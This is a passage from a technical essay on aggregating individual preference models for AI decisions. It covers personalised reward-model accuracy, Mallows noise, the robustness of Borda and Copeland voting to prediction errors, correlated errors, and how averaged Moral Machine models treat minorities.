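|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM, about 6 conversations per user | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries, up to 150 training pairs per user | 68.1% | 69.7% |
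| Lee, Kweon and colleagues | PRISM, about 6 conversations per user | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Lee, Kweon and colleagues | Reddit summaries, up to 150 training pairs per user | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Lee, Kweon and colleagues | Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 90.4% | 95.3% |

The two works started from different language models, so only the differences within a row are very informative, and one of those overstates the improvement. Cai and colleagues' best model used a newer embedding than most of its competitors. With the older embedding, it scored 64.9% on PRISM, half a point above the shared model. Several earlier personalised methods did worse than the shared model in the same test, one by almost three points.

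Models trained separately for each person do worst. *EXACT* (2026) tests separate reward models for ten PRISM users, with about 20 comparisons per user. Average accuracy ranged from 50% to 59%, depending on the underlying language model. When Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights independently, without the common starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell from about 65% to 63%.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, cites much larger gains, of 15–30%, on the LaMP benchmark. LaMP gives models a record of each user's past writing or ratings and tests them on tasks such as writing a headline in the user's style. The gains show that personal data can help a great deal when it is plentiful and the task depends on personal habits, but not that a handful of comparisons reveals someone's values.

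Cai and colleagues' model was about 38% accurate for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence that the model predicts a particular group's preferences poorly, because each user has few test comparisons. If the model were 65% accurate for every user and each had ten test comparisons, chance alone would put accuracy for the bottom tenth at about 37%. Testing this would take many more comparisons from the users for whom the model seems to do badly.

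### Errors with the same accuracy and different effects

Suppose 60 of 100 stakeholders prefer the pantry to the shelter and 40 prefer the shelter. Models that get 90 of the 100 people right can still produce very different votes:

| The ten people whose models are wrong | Predicted vote, pantry to shelter |
|---|---|
| Six pantry supporters and four shelter supporters | 58 to 42 |
| Ten shelter supporters | 70 to 30 |
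| Ten pantry supporters | 50 to 50 |

The first row shows the average effect of independent noise, which comes from chance in which questions a person got and how they answered that day. More answers per person reduce this noise, and it mostly cancels out across many people. Kahng and colleagues assume that all prediction errors are of this kind. They treat each person's predicted ranking as an independent random draw from a Mallows model centered on that person's true ranking. In this model, the probability of a ranking falls by a constant factor for every pair it puts in the wrong order.

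Their case for the Mallows model is that the food project trained and tested its models on pairs, and the Mallows model also counts errors by pairs. This is a good reason to measure errors that way, but it doesn't show that the errors are independent. The 90% figure is an average over comparisons, and it could arise even if everyone's model failed on the same tenth of them. The figure also depends on how different the tested options were, since near ties are harder to predict than obvious choices.

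Shrinkage towards the majority produces the second row. It comes from borrowing information from other people's answers, so it fades as each person answers more questions, but adding more people doesn't reduce it. Gârbacea cites studies in which models predicted the majority's preferences well but systematically mispredicted those of minority annotators. Shrinkage would produce this pattern, but so would poor coverage of minorities in the data.

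The third row could come from a bias that everyone's model shares, such as the one the food project risked by leaving out the type of organisation. Chatbot models carry a similar risk. All the personal models in *One Adapts to Any* use the same embedding, so a quality that the embedding doesn't record is missing for every user. Collecting more answers or adding more people won't fix this, so the developer has to change the features or the questions.

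The model can also have the wrong form. A linear utility function adds up separate contributions, so crossing illegally lowers the utility of saving a potential victim by the same amount, whoever they are. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) identifies Moral Machine dilemmas that a neural network predicted well and a simpler choice model predicted badly. One pattern was that people hold adults more responsible than children for crossing illegally. A linear model with separate weights for age and legality cannot capture this unless someone knows to add a feature such as "adult crossing illegally".

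Ordinary testing may not reveal that a model has the wrong functional form. Suppose a volunteer accepts any drive up to 30 minutes and refuses anything longer. If nearly all the questions involve short drives, a linear model will give drive time almost no weight and will score well on further questions of the same type. It will then assign the volunteer a 50-minute trip. The error depends on the length of the drive, and the test set contains too few long drives to reveal it.

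Many developers already have the data to look for each kind of error. They can check whether accuracy is lower for people who often disagree with the majority, whether different people's models fail on the same comparisons, and whether accuracy is lower on real decisions than on invented ones. The next step, choosing a voting rule, depends on all three results, which developers can't get from average accuracy alone.

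### When answers change

The errors discussed so far are gaps between a model's estimate and a person's preference. The person's answers may also reflect that preference poorly, or the person may have no settled preference.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over about two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10–18% of the time. They did so more often on questions they found difficult and took longer to answer. The researchers object to the usual practice of surveying each person once and treating the answers as fixed.

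One reply is that most answers did stay the same, and that a model can learn a person's usual answer even if some of their answers differ from it. Instability also limits measured accuracy. If two answers to the same question differ 18% of the time, and each is an independent draw, the person gives their usual answer 90% of the time. No model can predict more than 90% of their answers, even if it knows their usual answer to every question. The reply fails if moods or circumstances shift many answers together, because answers from a single session would then reflect those influences as well as the person's preferences.

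Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched two datasets for prompts of similar meaning that the same annotator had rated on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the researchers judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent. About 29% of annotators' ratings on these pairs differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

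The researchers then sorted the 44 exact repeats from PRISM by probable cause. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion but have to enter something. For example, one annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever seems relevant. The sorting relied on the researchers' own judgement. Only four of the 44 repeats concerned a question of values. Another 26 concerned greetings, other small talk or plain facts, and inconsistent ratings of these are weak evidence about whether people have stable views on issues such as euthanasia.

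PluriHarms provides more worrying evidence on aggregation. Annotators who were more consistent than average rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Excluding the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of annotators will flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes. But the 13-point gap means that the inconsistent ratings are not scattered evenly around the consistent ones, so treating them as independent noise would make the aggregate more permissive than the consistent annotators are.

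Dropping or discounting inconsistent annotators leaves a group that is stricter about harm than the original one. This corrects an error if the permissive annotators were careless, but if they held permissive views and expressed them inconsistently, it reduces or removes the weight of their real preferences. Demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't use them to identify unreliable annotators in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

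They also consider the reply that existing statistical models can handle all this. Bradley–Terry, for example, represents somebody who picks A in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A. They accept this reading for people who weigh real considerations differently from day to day, but object that the same 75% could come from someone with no preference who tends to click the first option. The fitted model would not distinguish the two. Randomising the order of the options fixes that case, because the habit then produces a 50–50 split, which the model represents as indifference. Differences in wording are harder to randomise away, because somebody has to decide which wordings mean the same thing.

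### When behaviour and stated preference disagree

Many systems infer preferences from what people do, without asking them. Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and likes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for participants with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. They asked participants about individual posts from both sets, including whether they wanted to see such posts.

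For political posts, the algorithm's selection was angrier and more hostile to the other side, and participants did not prefer it to the chronological one. The same people supplied the clicks and answered the questions, so a difference between two populations cannot explain the result. Engagement measured something other than what participants said they wanted. If anger draws clicks from nearly everybody, the error is also a shared bias, and data from millions more users would not correct it.

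Surveys may also be biased. People may say they want calm and balanced posts because that is the respectable answer, and their clicks may reflect their preferences more accurately. In the study, ranking by stated preference reduced angry and hostile content but risked showing people more posts from their own side. Neither measure is a neutral standard for correcting the other. A developer who uses clicks still has to justify inferring that people want what they click on, and for political posts the participants' own answers are evidence against that inference.

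In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of behavioural data can determine what a person wants, because behaviour depends on two unknowns: what the person wants and how they turn wants into actions. Suppose a volunteer always chooses the nearest recipient. The volunteer might like short drives and choose well, like long drives and always pick the option they like least, or have no preference and follow a habit. All three explanations predict every past and future choice equally well.

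In the Bradley–Terry formula, changing the sign of both β and every utility leaves the probability of every choice the same. A negative β describes a person who tends to choose what they like less. Modellers exclude this solution by requiring β to be positive, but no choice in the data supports that requirement.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest account that fits a person's behaviour, as scientists often do, doesn't reliably identify the person's real wants and flaws. A full description of those wants and flaws is enough to work out everything the person does. A short extra instruction can then turn that behaviour into a strange account, such as "this person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly". The strange account is therefore at most slightly more complicated than the true one, and may be much simpler.

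Assuming a positive β is arguably harmless, since nobody believes volunteers consistently choose what they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept this, because they claim that such assumptions must come from outside the behavioural data. The assumptions become contentious when a pattern of choices could plausibly reflect either irrationality or a preference. For example, employees' convenient choices in the food charity's dispatch records could mean that they cared little about need, or that they cared but were too busy to act on it. A model could be fitted to the records under either reading, and the choice of reading would change where the food goes. The project's hypothetical choices, which people made away from the pressure of a busy day, are better evidence of what they value, if a considered answer represents a person better than a hurried action does.

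## Choosing a voting rule that withstands prediction errors

Predicted rankings contain mistakes, which affect the result more under some voting rules than others. Kahng and colleagues prove that Borda count usually keeps the order of two options whose average scores are well apart, while every pairwise-majority consistent rule can reverse a clear majority. They use Borda count in the food charity's system partly for this reason. But the proof doesn't show that Borda count protects majorities from prediction errors, because in the example where the majority rules fail, Borda count ranks the minority's favourite higher even when every ballot is accurate.

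Noothigattu and colleagues merged people's models into a single model for self-driving cars. Almost all reasonable voting rules agree on a model of that form, so the team did not have to choose between them. The choice matters when a system takes a separate vote from each person's model.

### The Mallows error model

Kahng and colleagues, as noted earlier, draw each predicted ranking from a Mallows model centred on the person's true ranking. If d is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders, the probability of a predicted ranking is

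Pr(predicted ranking) = r^d / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The noise level r, which most papers write as φ, lies between 0 and 1. When r is close to 0, the prediction is nearly always exact, and when r is 1, every ranking is equally likely.

Suppose someone ranks a pantry first, a shelter second and an after-school programme third, and r is 0.5. The model predicts this exact ranking 38% of the time and its reverse 5% of the time. It puts the pantry above the shelter 67% of the time and the pantry above the programme 76% of the time. The model swaps options that are next to each other in the true ranking more often than options that are far apart, and both theorems depend on this.

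Statisticians usually apply the Mallows model to voters who are all trying to identify one correct ranking. Here each person has their own correct ranking, so disagreement between people doesn't count as error.

To use the model, a developer has to convert measured accuracy into a noise level. For neighbouring options the accuracy is 1/(1 + r), so 90% accuracy would mean r = 1/9. But test questions seldom compare immediate neighbours. A model that got 90% of neighbours right would almost never misorder options 30 places apart, which Kahng and colleagues considered too optimistic. They suppose instead that the measured accuracy p applies to a person's first choice and the option in place κ, which gives

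p = κ/(1 − r^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − r^(κ−1))

The table shows what 90% accuracy implies for different values of κ.

| Options that the model orders correctly 90% of the time | Noise level r | Accuracy on neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.11 | 90% |
| First and tenth | 0.71 | 58% |
| First and thirtieth | 0.90 | 53% |

Real tests include questions at many distances, so nobody observes κ directly. Still, a model that is 90% accurate on a test may be little better than a coin toss at ordering a person's two favourite options.

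### Why Borda count is stable

An option's average Borda score is the number of options that an average ballot places below it. The first theorem concerns two options, x and y, where x's true average score is higher by at least 2s. For any accuracy above 50% and any positive ε, there is a constant T such that, if s is at least T · κ log κ, Borda count on the predicted ballots puts x above y with probability at least 1 − εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. For any ε below 1, the chance of a mistake therefore falls exponentially as voters are added.

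The proof first bounds the error on a single ballot, where the chance that a prediction moves an option s or more places in a given direction is at most r^s/(1 − r). For the option's average score to fall by s, the n ballots together must move it down by ns places. Because the errors are independent, the single-ballot bounds multiply, so the chance of any particular division of those places among the ballots is at most r^(ns)/(1 − r)ⁿ. Adding up all the possible divisions gives a larger bound, but it is still a number raised to the power n, and that number is below 1 once s is large enough. The two options can change order only if x falls by at least s or y rises by at least s, so doubling the bound covers both cases.

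With 100 voters and r = 0.71, the bound is informative only when two options' average scores differ by about 35 places. Among 40 options the largest possible difference is 39, so the theorem covers almost no pairs. A 35-place difference is easier to meet among several hundred recipients.

Kahng and colleagues used simulations to test smaller gaps in scores. They generated true rankings for 100 voters and 40 options, produced many noisy versions of each profile, and measured how often Borda count reversed each pair. When the true rankings clustered around one common ranking, they saw no reversals at noise levels of 0.3 or below. For the closest pairs, the reversal rate was under 1% at a noise level of 0.4 and close to 50% at 0.9. The rate fell quickly as the gap grew in every setting, including when the electorate was divided between two opposite rankings.

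The simulations used the same noise level for disagreement between people and for the models' prediction errors, so they don't cover the case where people mostly agree but the models are poor. They also tested only Borda count, so they can't show that it does better than other rules.

### How a majority reverses

The second theorem shows that for any noise level strictly between 0 and 1, any number of options from three up, and any large enough electorate, there is a profile on which every pairwise-majority consistent rule will probably return the wrong ranking. The true majorities in this profile are large and contain no cycle. The predicted majorities probably contain no cycle either, but give a different ranking.

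The proof uses two groups of voters. Suppose there are ten options. The first group, with 55% of the voters, ranks X first and Y second. The second group, with the other 45%, ranks Y first and X last. Everyone agrees on the order of the other eight options. X beats Y by 55 to 45, and any pairwise-majority consistent rule ranks X first.

Now suppose the models are 90% accurate on neighbouring options. X and Y are neighbours for the first group, so one in ten of that group's models puts Y above X. For the second group they are nine places apart, and the chance of an error is about one in 50 million. The predicted support for X over Y is

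0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.00 = 0.495

Y now beats X by 50.5 to 49.5, and every pairwise-majority consistent rule ranks Y first.

Adding voters makes this worse. X keeps its majority by luck about 35% of the time with 100 voters, but only about 1% of the time with 10,000, because its predicted share tends to be closer to 49.5%.

The majority reverses because only the models of X's supporters make errors. These supporters rank Y just below X, so their models easily confuse the two, while Y's supporters rank X so far below Y that their models do not. If the models got 10% of both groups wrong, X would still win with 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 54%. With only three options, Y's supporters would rank X two places below Y, a few of their models would err in X's favour, and X would narrowly win with 50.4%.

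Prediction errors can reverse much larger majorities if the 90% figure comes from comparisons between first and tenth choices. Accuracy on adjacent choices is then 58%, and in an electorate choosing among 40 options, even an 85% majority for X would shrink to just under 50%.

### What Borda count measures

Borda count gives the same winner before and after the errors in this example, but that winner is Y:

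| | Average score of X | Average score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| True ballots | 4.95 | 8.45 |
| Predicted ballots | 4.94 | 8.38 |

Y is ahead by 3.5 places on the true ballots because nobody ranks it below second, while 45% of voters rank X last. A small change in the scores can't close that gap. Someone who thinks the 55% majority should prevail would get the wrong outcome from Borda count even with perfect predictions, but from the Copeland rule only with poor predictions.

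Y may well be the better choice, like the shelter in the five-person example, but that argument for Borda count doesn't depend on prediction errors, since it would be equally good if everybody voted in person.

The two theorems also define a clear result differently. The first assumes a wide gap in average position, and the second assumes a large majority. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not directly comparable, but conclude that Borda's notion of a margin is inherently more robust to noise.

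Borda count can reverse in the same persistent way when average scores are close. Suppose 51% of voters rank A, B and C in the first three places among ten options, and 49% rank C, B and A. The average score is 8.02 for A and 8.00 for B. An option in first place can only fall, so noise lowers A's average more than B's. With 90% accuracy on neighbouring options, the expected scores become 7.954 for A and 7.975 for B, and with enough voters, Borda count will almost certainly put B ahead. The majority rules keep A ahead, with 50.8% of voters predicted to prefer A to B. The first theorem doesn't rule out Borda count's reversal because it doesn't apply to gaps this small.

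Either kind of rule can fail on a suitable profile, so performance on ordinary profiles also matters. In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) added Mallows noise to simulated elections with 100 voters and ten candidates, and measured how much it took before the original winner won less than half the time. Copeland and Borda winners withstood the most noise, followed by those of Bucklin (which looks for the candidate that a majority ranks near the top), single transferable vote and plurality. When the original ballots were completely random, plurality and single transferable vote winners began to win less than half the time once the noise misordered about 10% of the pairs of candidates on each ballot, compared with about 20% for the other three rules.

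Copeland is a pairwise-majority consistent rule, so this result suggests that profiles like the one in the second theorem are unusual. However, the same weakness appeared when Boehmer and colleagues split the electorate into two halves with opposite rankings. Copeland winners became fragile because, as with X, the winner's own supporters ranked the runner-up directly below the winner.

Other evidence also favours Borda count under independent noise. In *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017), a study of committee elections, a version of Borda count needed the most random swaps before the outcome changed, and a version of Copeland came second. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) conjectures that Borda count best preserves an election's outcome among a broad class of rules, and proves a weak form of the conjecture. None of this supports choosing plurality for predicted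 votes. The difference between Borda and Copeland is too small to override a preference for average position, which Borda measures, or majority support, which Copeland measures.

### Shared errors

All of these results assume that errors are independent, but models that share features or an embedding can be wrong together. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much this matters. If the errors of n voters have a correlation of γ, their average is only as precise as that of

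n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten, and a million voters still count as about ten. The exponential improvement in the first theorem would stop there.

Panels of language models that judge texts show the same effect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge outperformed the panel's majority vote, because the other judges mostly repeated each other's mistakes.

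Simulated elections also show errors that lean one way. In *General Decision Models* (2026), language models predicted how individual US voters would choose between Harris and Trump, and every run overestimated the Democratic share. When the models saw only demographic data, every state they got wrong was one they called for Harris but Trump won, despite thousands of simulated voters per state. The noise also differed between groups, with simulated liberal Republicans switching to Harris about twice as often as simulated conservative Democrats switched to Trump.

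Running several models for each person doesn't necessarily reduce prediction error. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) proves that if several predicted vote shares are each within ε of the truth, so is their average. But if every prediction is off by ε in the same direction, the average is too. No voting rule that uses only the ballots can remove such a bias, because the same ballots could have come from accurate models of a different electorate.

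### Near-duplicate options

Borda scores also depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose 60 people prefer the pantry to the shelter and 40 prefer the shelter. With only these two options, the pantry wins. Now the shelter opens an annex, and everyone ranks it just below the shelter:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | pantry | shelter | annex |
| 40 | shelter | annex | pantry |

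The pantry gets 120 points, the shelter 140 and the annex 40, so the shelter wins. Nobody has changed their preference between the pantry and the shelter, and the pantry still beats each alternative 60 to 40 head to head.

Predicted ballots make this problem more likely. An annex has nearly the same features as the shelter, so a fitted model will rank the two next to each other for almost everyone. People casting their own ballots might know of differences that the features leave out. According to *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026), fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward model corresponds to Borda count, so developers who do this face the same sensitivity.

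Random errors break up only some of these awkward patterns. In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) started from the worst possible profile and added a little independent noise to each ballot. The noise removes some failures, such as ties and cases where a small group can change the result, because these occur only near a dividing line between outcomes. It does not remove failures that fill a whole region of possible profiles, including Borda count's dependence on other options and its failure to follow majorities. In the annex example, the shelter leads by 20 points, so small changes to a few ballots would leave it ahead.

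### Correcting the tallies

If developers know how often the models err, they can try to correct the vote instead of changing the rule. The adjusted count method, which *AuAu* (2026) uses to correct an AI judge's estimates of authoritarian content, does this with two error rates:

true share = (predicted share − false rate) / (hit rate − false rate)

For the contest between X and Y, the hit rate is the share of X's supporters whose models predict X, and the false rate is the share of Y's supporters whose models predict X. In the worked example, these rates are 90% and almost zero, so the corrected share is 0.495/0.9 = 55%, which restores X's majority.

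A developer who knows only that the models are 90% accurate might use 90% and 10%. The corrected share is then (0.495 − 0.1)/0.8 = 49.4%, and Y still wins. A correction that assumes equal error rates on both sides can change the size of a majority but never move a share across 50%, so knowing only the average accuracy doesn't help when prediction errors have reversed the majority.

Even separate error rates for the two sides may not carry over to a new decision. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) states that such corrections assume the chance of misclassifying something depends only on its true category. For votes, this means a model is as likely to misjudge someone who barely prefers X as someone who strongly prefers it. If that is false and the next decision involves more people who barely prefer X, the old rates will be wrong.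 The rates also differ between pairs of options, and 40 options make 780 pairs with two rates each.

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that makes no assumption about how the predictions err. It ranks language models by human preference, using many comparisons by an AI judge and a few by people. It corrects the tally of AI answers by adding the average difference between human and AI answers on the comparisons that both made.

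Suppose models of 10,000 stakeholders predict that 49.5% prefer X to Y, and a developer asks a random 200 of them which they prefer. Eleven prefer X although their models predicted Y, and there are no errors in the other direction. The correction is 11/200, or 5.5 points, which gives X a corrected share of 55% with a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 points. The 200 answers alone would give a margin of about 6.9 points, too wide to show that X has a majority, so the predictions are still useful even though they picked the wrong winner.

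The method suits Borda count particularly well. Chatzi and colleagues rank each language model by its average chance of being preferred to a rival. Ties aside, this is the model's average Borda score divided by the number of rivals. Their procedure gives each model a range of possible ranks. As the human sample grows, the probability that every range contains the model's true rank reaches at least a level the developer chooses, such as 95%.

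A small sample gives no exact guarantee, and its people and options must be representative of those in the full vote. The food charity also can't survey a random sample each time a donation arrives, but it could do so occasionally for common types of decision and check whether the correction stays stable.

### Rules for corrupted or missing votes

Researchers have designed other voting rules for ballots that they can't fully trust. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (Liu and Moitra, 2021) assumes that colluding voters control some of the ballots. *Modal Ranking* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah) looks for a rule that works under many kinds of noise. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) presents Mehestan, a rule for voters who each score only a few options. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) studies yes-or-no decisions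 when the distribution of preferences is unknown.

| Rule | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Moitra's rule | Comes close to the central ranking, with an error that doesn't grow with the number of options | Fewer than 10% of ballots are corrupt, and the rest follow one Mallows model |
| Modal ranking (choose the most common ballot) | Finds the true ranking under any noise that makes rankings closer to it more likely | One true ranking and an enormous number of ballots |
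| Mehestan | Limits each voter's effect on any score, and recovers preferences that everyone shares | For the second part, enough voters per option, and options in common between voters |
| Weighted majority without ties | At least one person agrees with the outcome more than half the time | Two options |

The first two rules don't suit an electorate that really disagrees. Liu and Moitra's rule assumes that honest ballots are scattered around a single ranking, so in the example with X and Y the 45% minority would count as corrupt, far above the rule's 10% limit. The rule also needs many ballots. With 40 options and 5% corruption, on the order of 640,000 suffice, multiplied by some logarithmic factors.

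Modal ranking would keep X first in the worked example, provided everyone in each group has the same complete ranking. Errors spread over many different rankings, so exact copies of the larger group's ranking remain the most common. But with 40 options there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible rankings, so in practice every ballot would probably be unique. If a few ballots matched, their ranking would win regardless of all the other ballots.

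Mehestan is more useful when data are sparse, because it can work with the scores people gave without needing predictions for the rest. It first rescales each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then compares pairs of voters on the options both have scored, and stretches and shifts their scores to put them on a common scale. Finally, it combines the scores for each option using a modified median, which starts at zero and lets each voter pull it only a limited distance. Removing any one voter changes no score by more than L, a limit the developer chooses.

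A stricter limit requires more voters. If the four options' true values are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and L is 0.1, the proof requires 1,280 voters to score each option. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 options, Mehestan recovered shared preferences well when voters scored enough options. When they scored very few, simply rescaling each voter's scores and taking the median worked better.

The limit contains the damage from a few bad models but not from an error that many models share. If a hundred models err together, they can move a score by up to 100L. The rule is also guaranteed to recover preferences only when everyone agrees. Developers most need a voting rule for disputes between a majority and a minority, but Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with such a limit can guarantee recovering a preference that only a majority shares.

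The guarantee for weighted majority rules is weak but covers every possible distribution of preferences. Nakada and colleagues prove that, with two options, no other kind of rule has this guarantee. However, a rule that gives one person all the weight also has it, so the result doesn't show how to choose the weights. The result also concerns uncertainty about what people will want, not errors in the ballots.

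### Flagging close calls

Whatever the rule, developers need to know which results could have been different without prediction errors. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) proves that errors, even if they aren't independent, can shrink the leader's lead by at most twice the average error per voter. If 10% of the predictions on a pair are wrong, a lead of more than 20 points (a vote more lopsided than 60 to 40) is safe. In the worked example, 5.5% of predictions are wrong, so a safe lead would have to exceed 11 points, but Y's predicted lead is only one point.

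Similar reasoning works for Borda count. If predictions misplace each of the two leading options by three places on average, prediction errors cannot reverse a lead of more than six places in average score. The relevant error rate is the one for the options being compared, which may be far higher than the average over all test questions if those options are similar.

This test is cautious and will flag many correct results. Boehmer and colleagues' less strict method replaces each predicted ballot with a random ranking near it, recomputes the winner, and repeats this several hundred times. This is more informative than the gap in scores alone. In Formula 1 seasons, where each race acts as a ballot, the correlation between the champion's lead in points and their robustness was only 0.66. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) also found that Borda winners who led by fewer than 10 points could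 be quite robust or very fragile.

Resampling of this kind adds independent noise, so an option can keep winning even if it wins only because of an error shared across people's models. To look for shared errors, developers can refit everyone's model with a feature added or removed and see whether the winner changes.

Developers can combine these tests in the following order:

1. Decide whether majority support or average position should settle the matter, as if all the ballots were accurate. If the stakeholders would want X to win the 55–45 vote, Borda count is the wrong rule. With only two options, the two criteria agree.
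2. If using Borda count, merge near-duplicate options by a method chosen before seeing the results.
3. Compare predictions with people's direct answers, and measure errors separately for similar and dissimilar options and for the supporters of each side.
4. Accept the result if the lead is larger than those errors could explain.
5. Otherwise, resample the ballots and refit the models. If the winner changes often, ask a random sample of stakeholders about the leading options and correct the tally.
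6. If the corrected lead is still within its margin of error, treat the result as a tie and pass it to a person. In the food charity's system, an employee can click on a recommended recipient to see its average predicted rank among donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, and the features on which it stands out.

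## Merging everyone into a single model

A vote among individual models requires developers to keep every model and run all of them for each decision. Many systems avoid this by merging people's preferences into one model in advance. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a model to each person and averaged the models, while developers using RLHF usually pool everybody's comparisons and fit one reward model. Neither method requires anyone to choose a voting rule, but merging still resolves disagreements in a particular way, which may not be one the developers would have chosen openly.

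### Averaging people's weights

Noothigattu and colleagues used the 18 million Moral Machine comparisons described earlier to fit 23 weights for each of 1.3 million visitors, then took the mean of each weight across visitors. A car using the system would score each option with the mean weights and pick the one with the highest score. Because each score is a weighted sum, an option's score under the mean weights equals the mean of its scores under the individual models.

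Averaging has two advantages. It preserves unanimous preferences, because if every person's model scores one option above another, the mean does too. An option's score also doesn't depend on which other options are on the list. In the annex example from the previous section, adding the annex would leave the scores of the pantry and the shelter unchanged.

The plain mean gives more influence to people with larger weights, though. Large weights may reflect strong preferences or merely consistent answers, and about 14 answers per visitor are often too few to limit how large the weights get.

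### Why every voting rule agrees on the merged model

Noothigattu and colleagues treat the merged model as an electorate. The model adds random noise to each option's score and ranks the options by the results, and the probability of a ranking stands for the share of voters who hold it. They prove that the option with the highest score before noise is added wins, or ties for first, under every voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike (neutrality), and never hurts an option for moving up people's rankings (monotonicity). Plurality, Borda count and Copeland all meet these conditions.

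The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a has a higher score than b. Any ranking with a above b is then at least as common as its counterpart, the same ranking with a and b swapped, because the noise is more likely to preserve the order of the scores than to reverse it. Now suppose a rule elects b but not a. Wherever a ranking with a above b is more common than its counterpart, swap a and b in the surplus copies. Each swap moves b up and a down, so by monotonicity b still wins and a still loses. But the result is the original electorate with a and b exchanged throughout, so by neutrality a must win. This is a contradiction, so no such rule can elect b without a.

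The argument assumes that every ranking is a noisy version of one opinion, which need not be true of real voters or their individual models. In the earlier example, 60% of voters care only about nearness and 40% only about need. The pantry scores 0.6 for nearness and 0.1 for need, and the shelter scores 0.4 and 0.9. If each voter has a weight of 10 on the feature they care about, and the noise is what Noothigattu and colleagues assume, the individual models predict that 59% of voters prefer the pantry, so it wins under any ordinary rule.

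The mean weights are 6 and 4, which give the pantry a score of 4 and the shelter a score of 6. In the merged model, 98% of voters therefore prefer the shelter. Every voting rule selects the shelter because averaging has already removed the disagreement. The shelter may still be the better choice because its average utility is higher, but that is an argument for maximising average utility, and the agreement among voting rules does not strengthen it.

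Noothigattu and colleagues also measured how often merging changes the outcome. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the merged model's choice matched the Borda winner among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. In simulations with five options, agreement reached 93.9%, but the simulated voters were scattered around one common set of weights, which favours merging.

The Moral Machine figures show that merging loses little on a typical dilemma, but they are weaker evidence about dilemmas that divide people. If only one test dilemma in ten were seriously disputed, a mismatch rate of 1.8% could mean that the merged model got 18% of those wrong. The test also compares the merged model with individual models fitted to the same few answers, so it cannot detect errors common to both.

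Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of a few models might be more accurate than one. Their theorem would not cover a mixture, so developers would have to choose a voting rule after all.

### How a minority fares under averaging

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how averaging affects a minority in a population of two groups. Everyone within a group has the same weights, and both groups' weight vectors have length 1. The groups differ only in size and in the direction of their vectors. The angle between the vectors ranges from 0°, where the groups agree on everything, to 180°, where they disagree on everything.

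The difference between two randomly drawn options is equally likely to point in any direction. Two weight vectors then rank the options differently with a probability equal to the angle between the vectors divided by 180°. The merged vector lies between the two groups' vectors, so whenever it disagrees with the majority it agrees with the minority. This gives

share of disputes the minority wins = (angle between merged and majority vectors) / (angle between minority and majority vectors)

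Take a minority of 30% whose vector is at 90° to the majority's. The merged vector has a component of 0.7 along the majority's vector and 0.3 along the minority's, so its angle from the majority's is arctan(0.3/0.7), or 23.2°. The minority wins 23.2/90, or 26%, of disputes. The same calculation works for other angles:

| Angle between the groups | Share of decisions disputed | Angle from majority to merged vector | Disputes the minority wins |
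|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4% |

When the groups nearly agree, the minority wins disputes in proportion to its size. As the groups move apart, the minority wins a smaller share, because opposite parts of the two vectors cancel. When the vectors are 170° apart, disputes are most common, but the minority loses nearly all of them because almost all of its vector cancels against the majority's.

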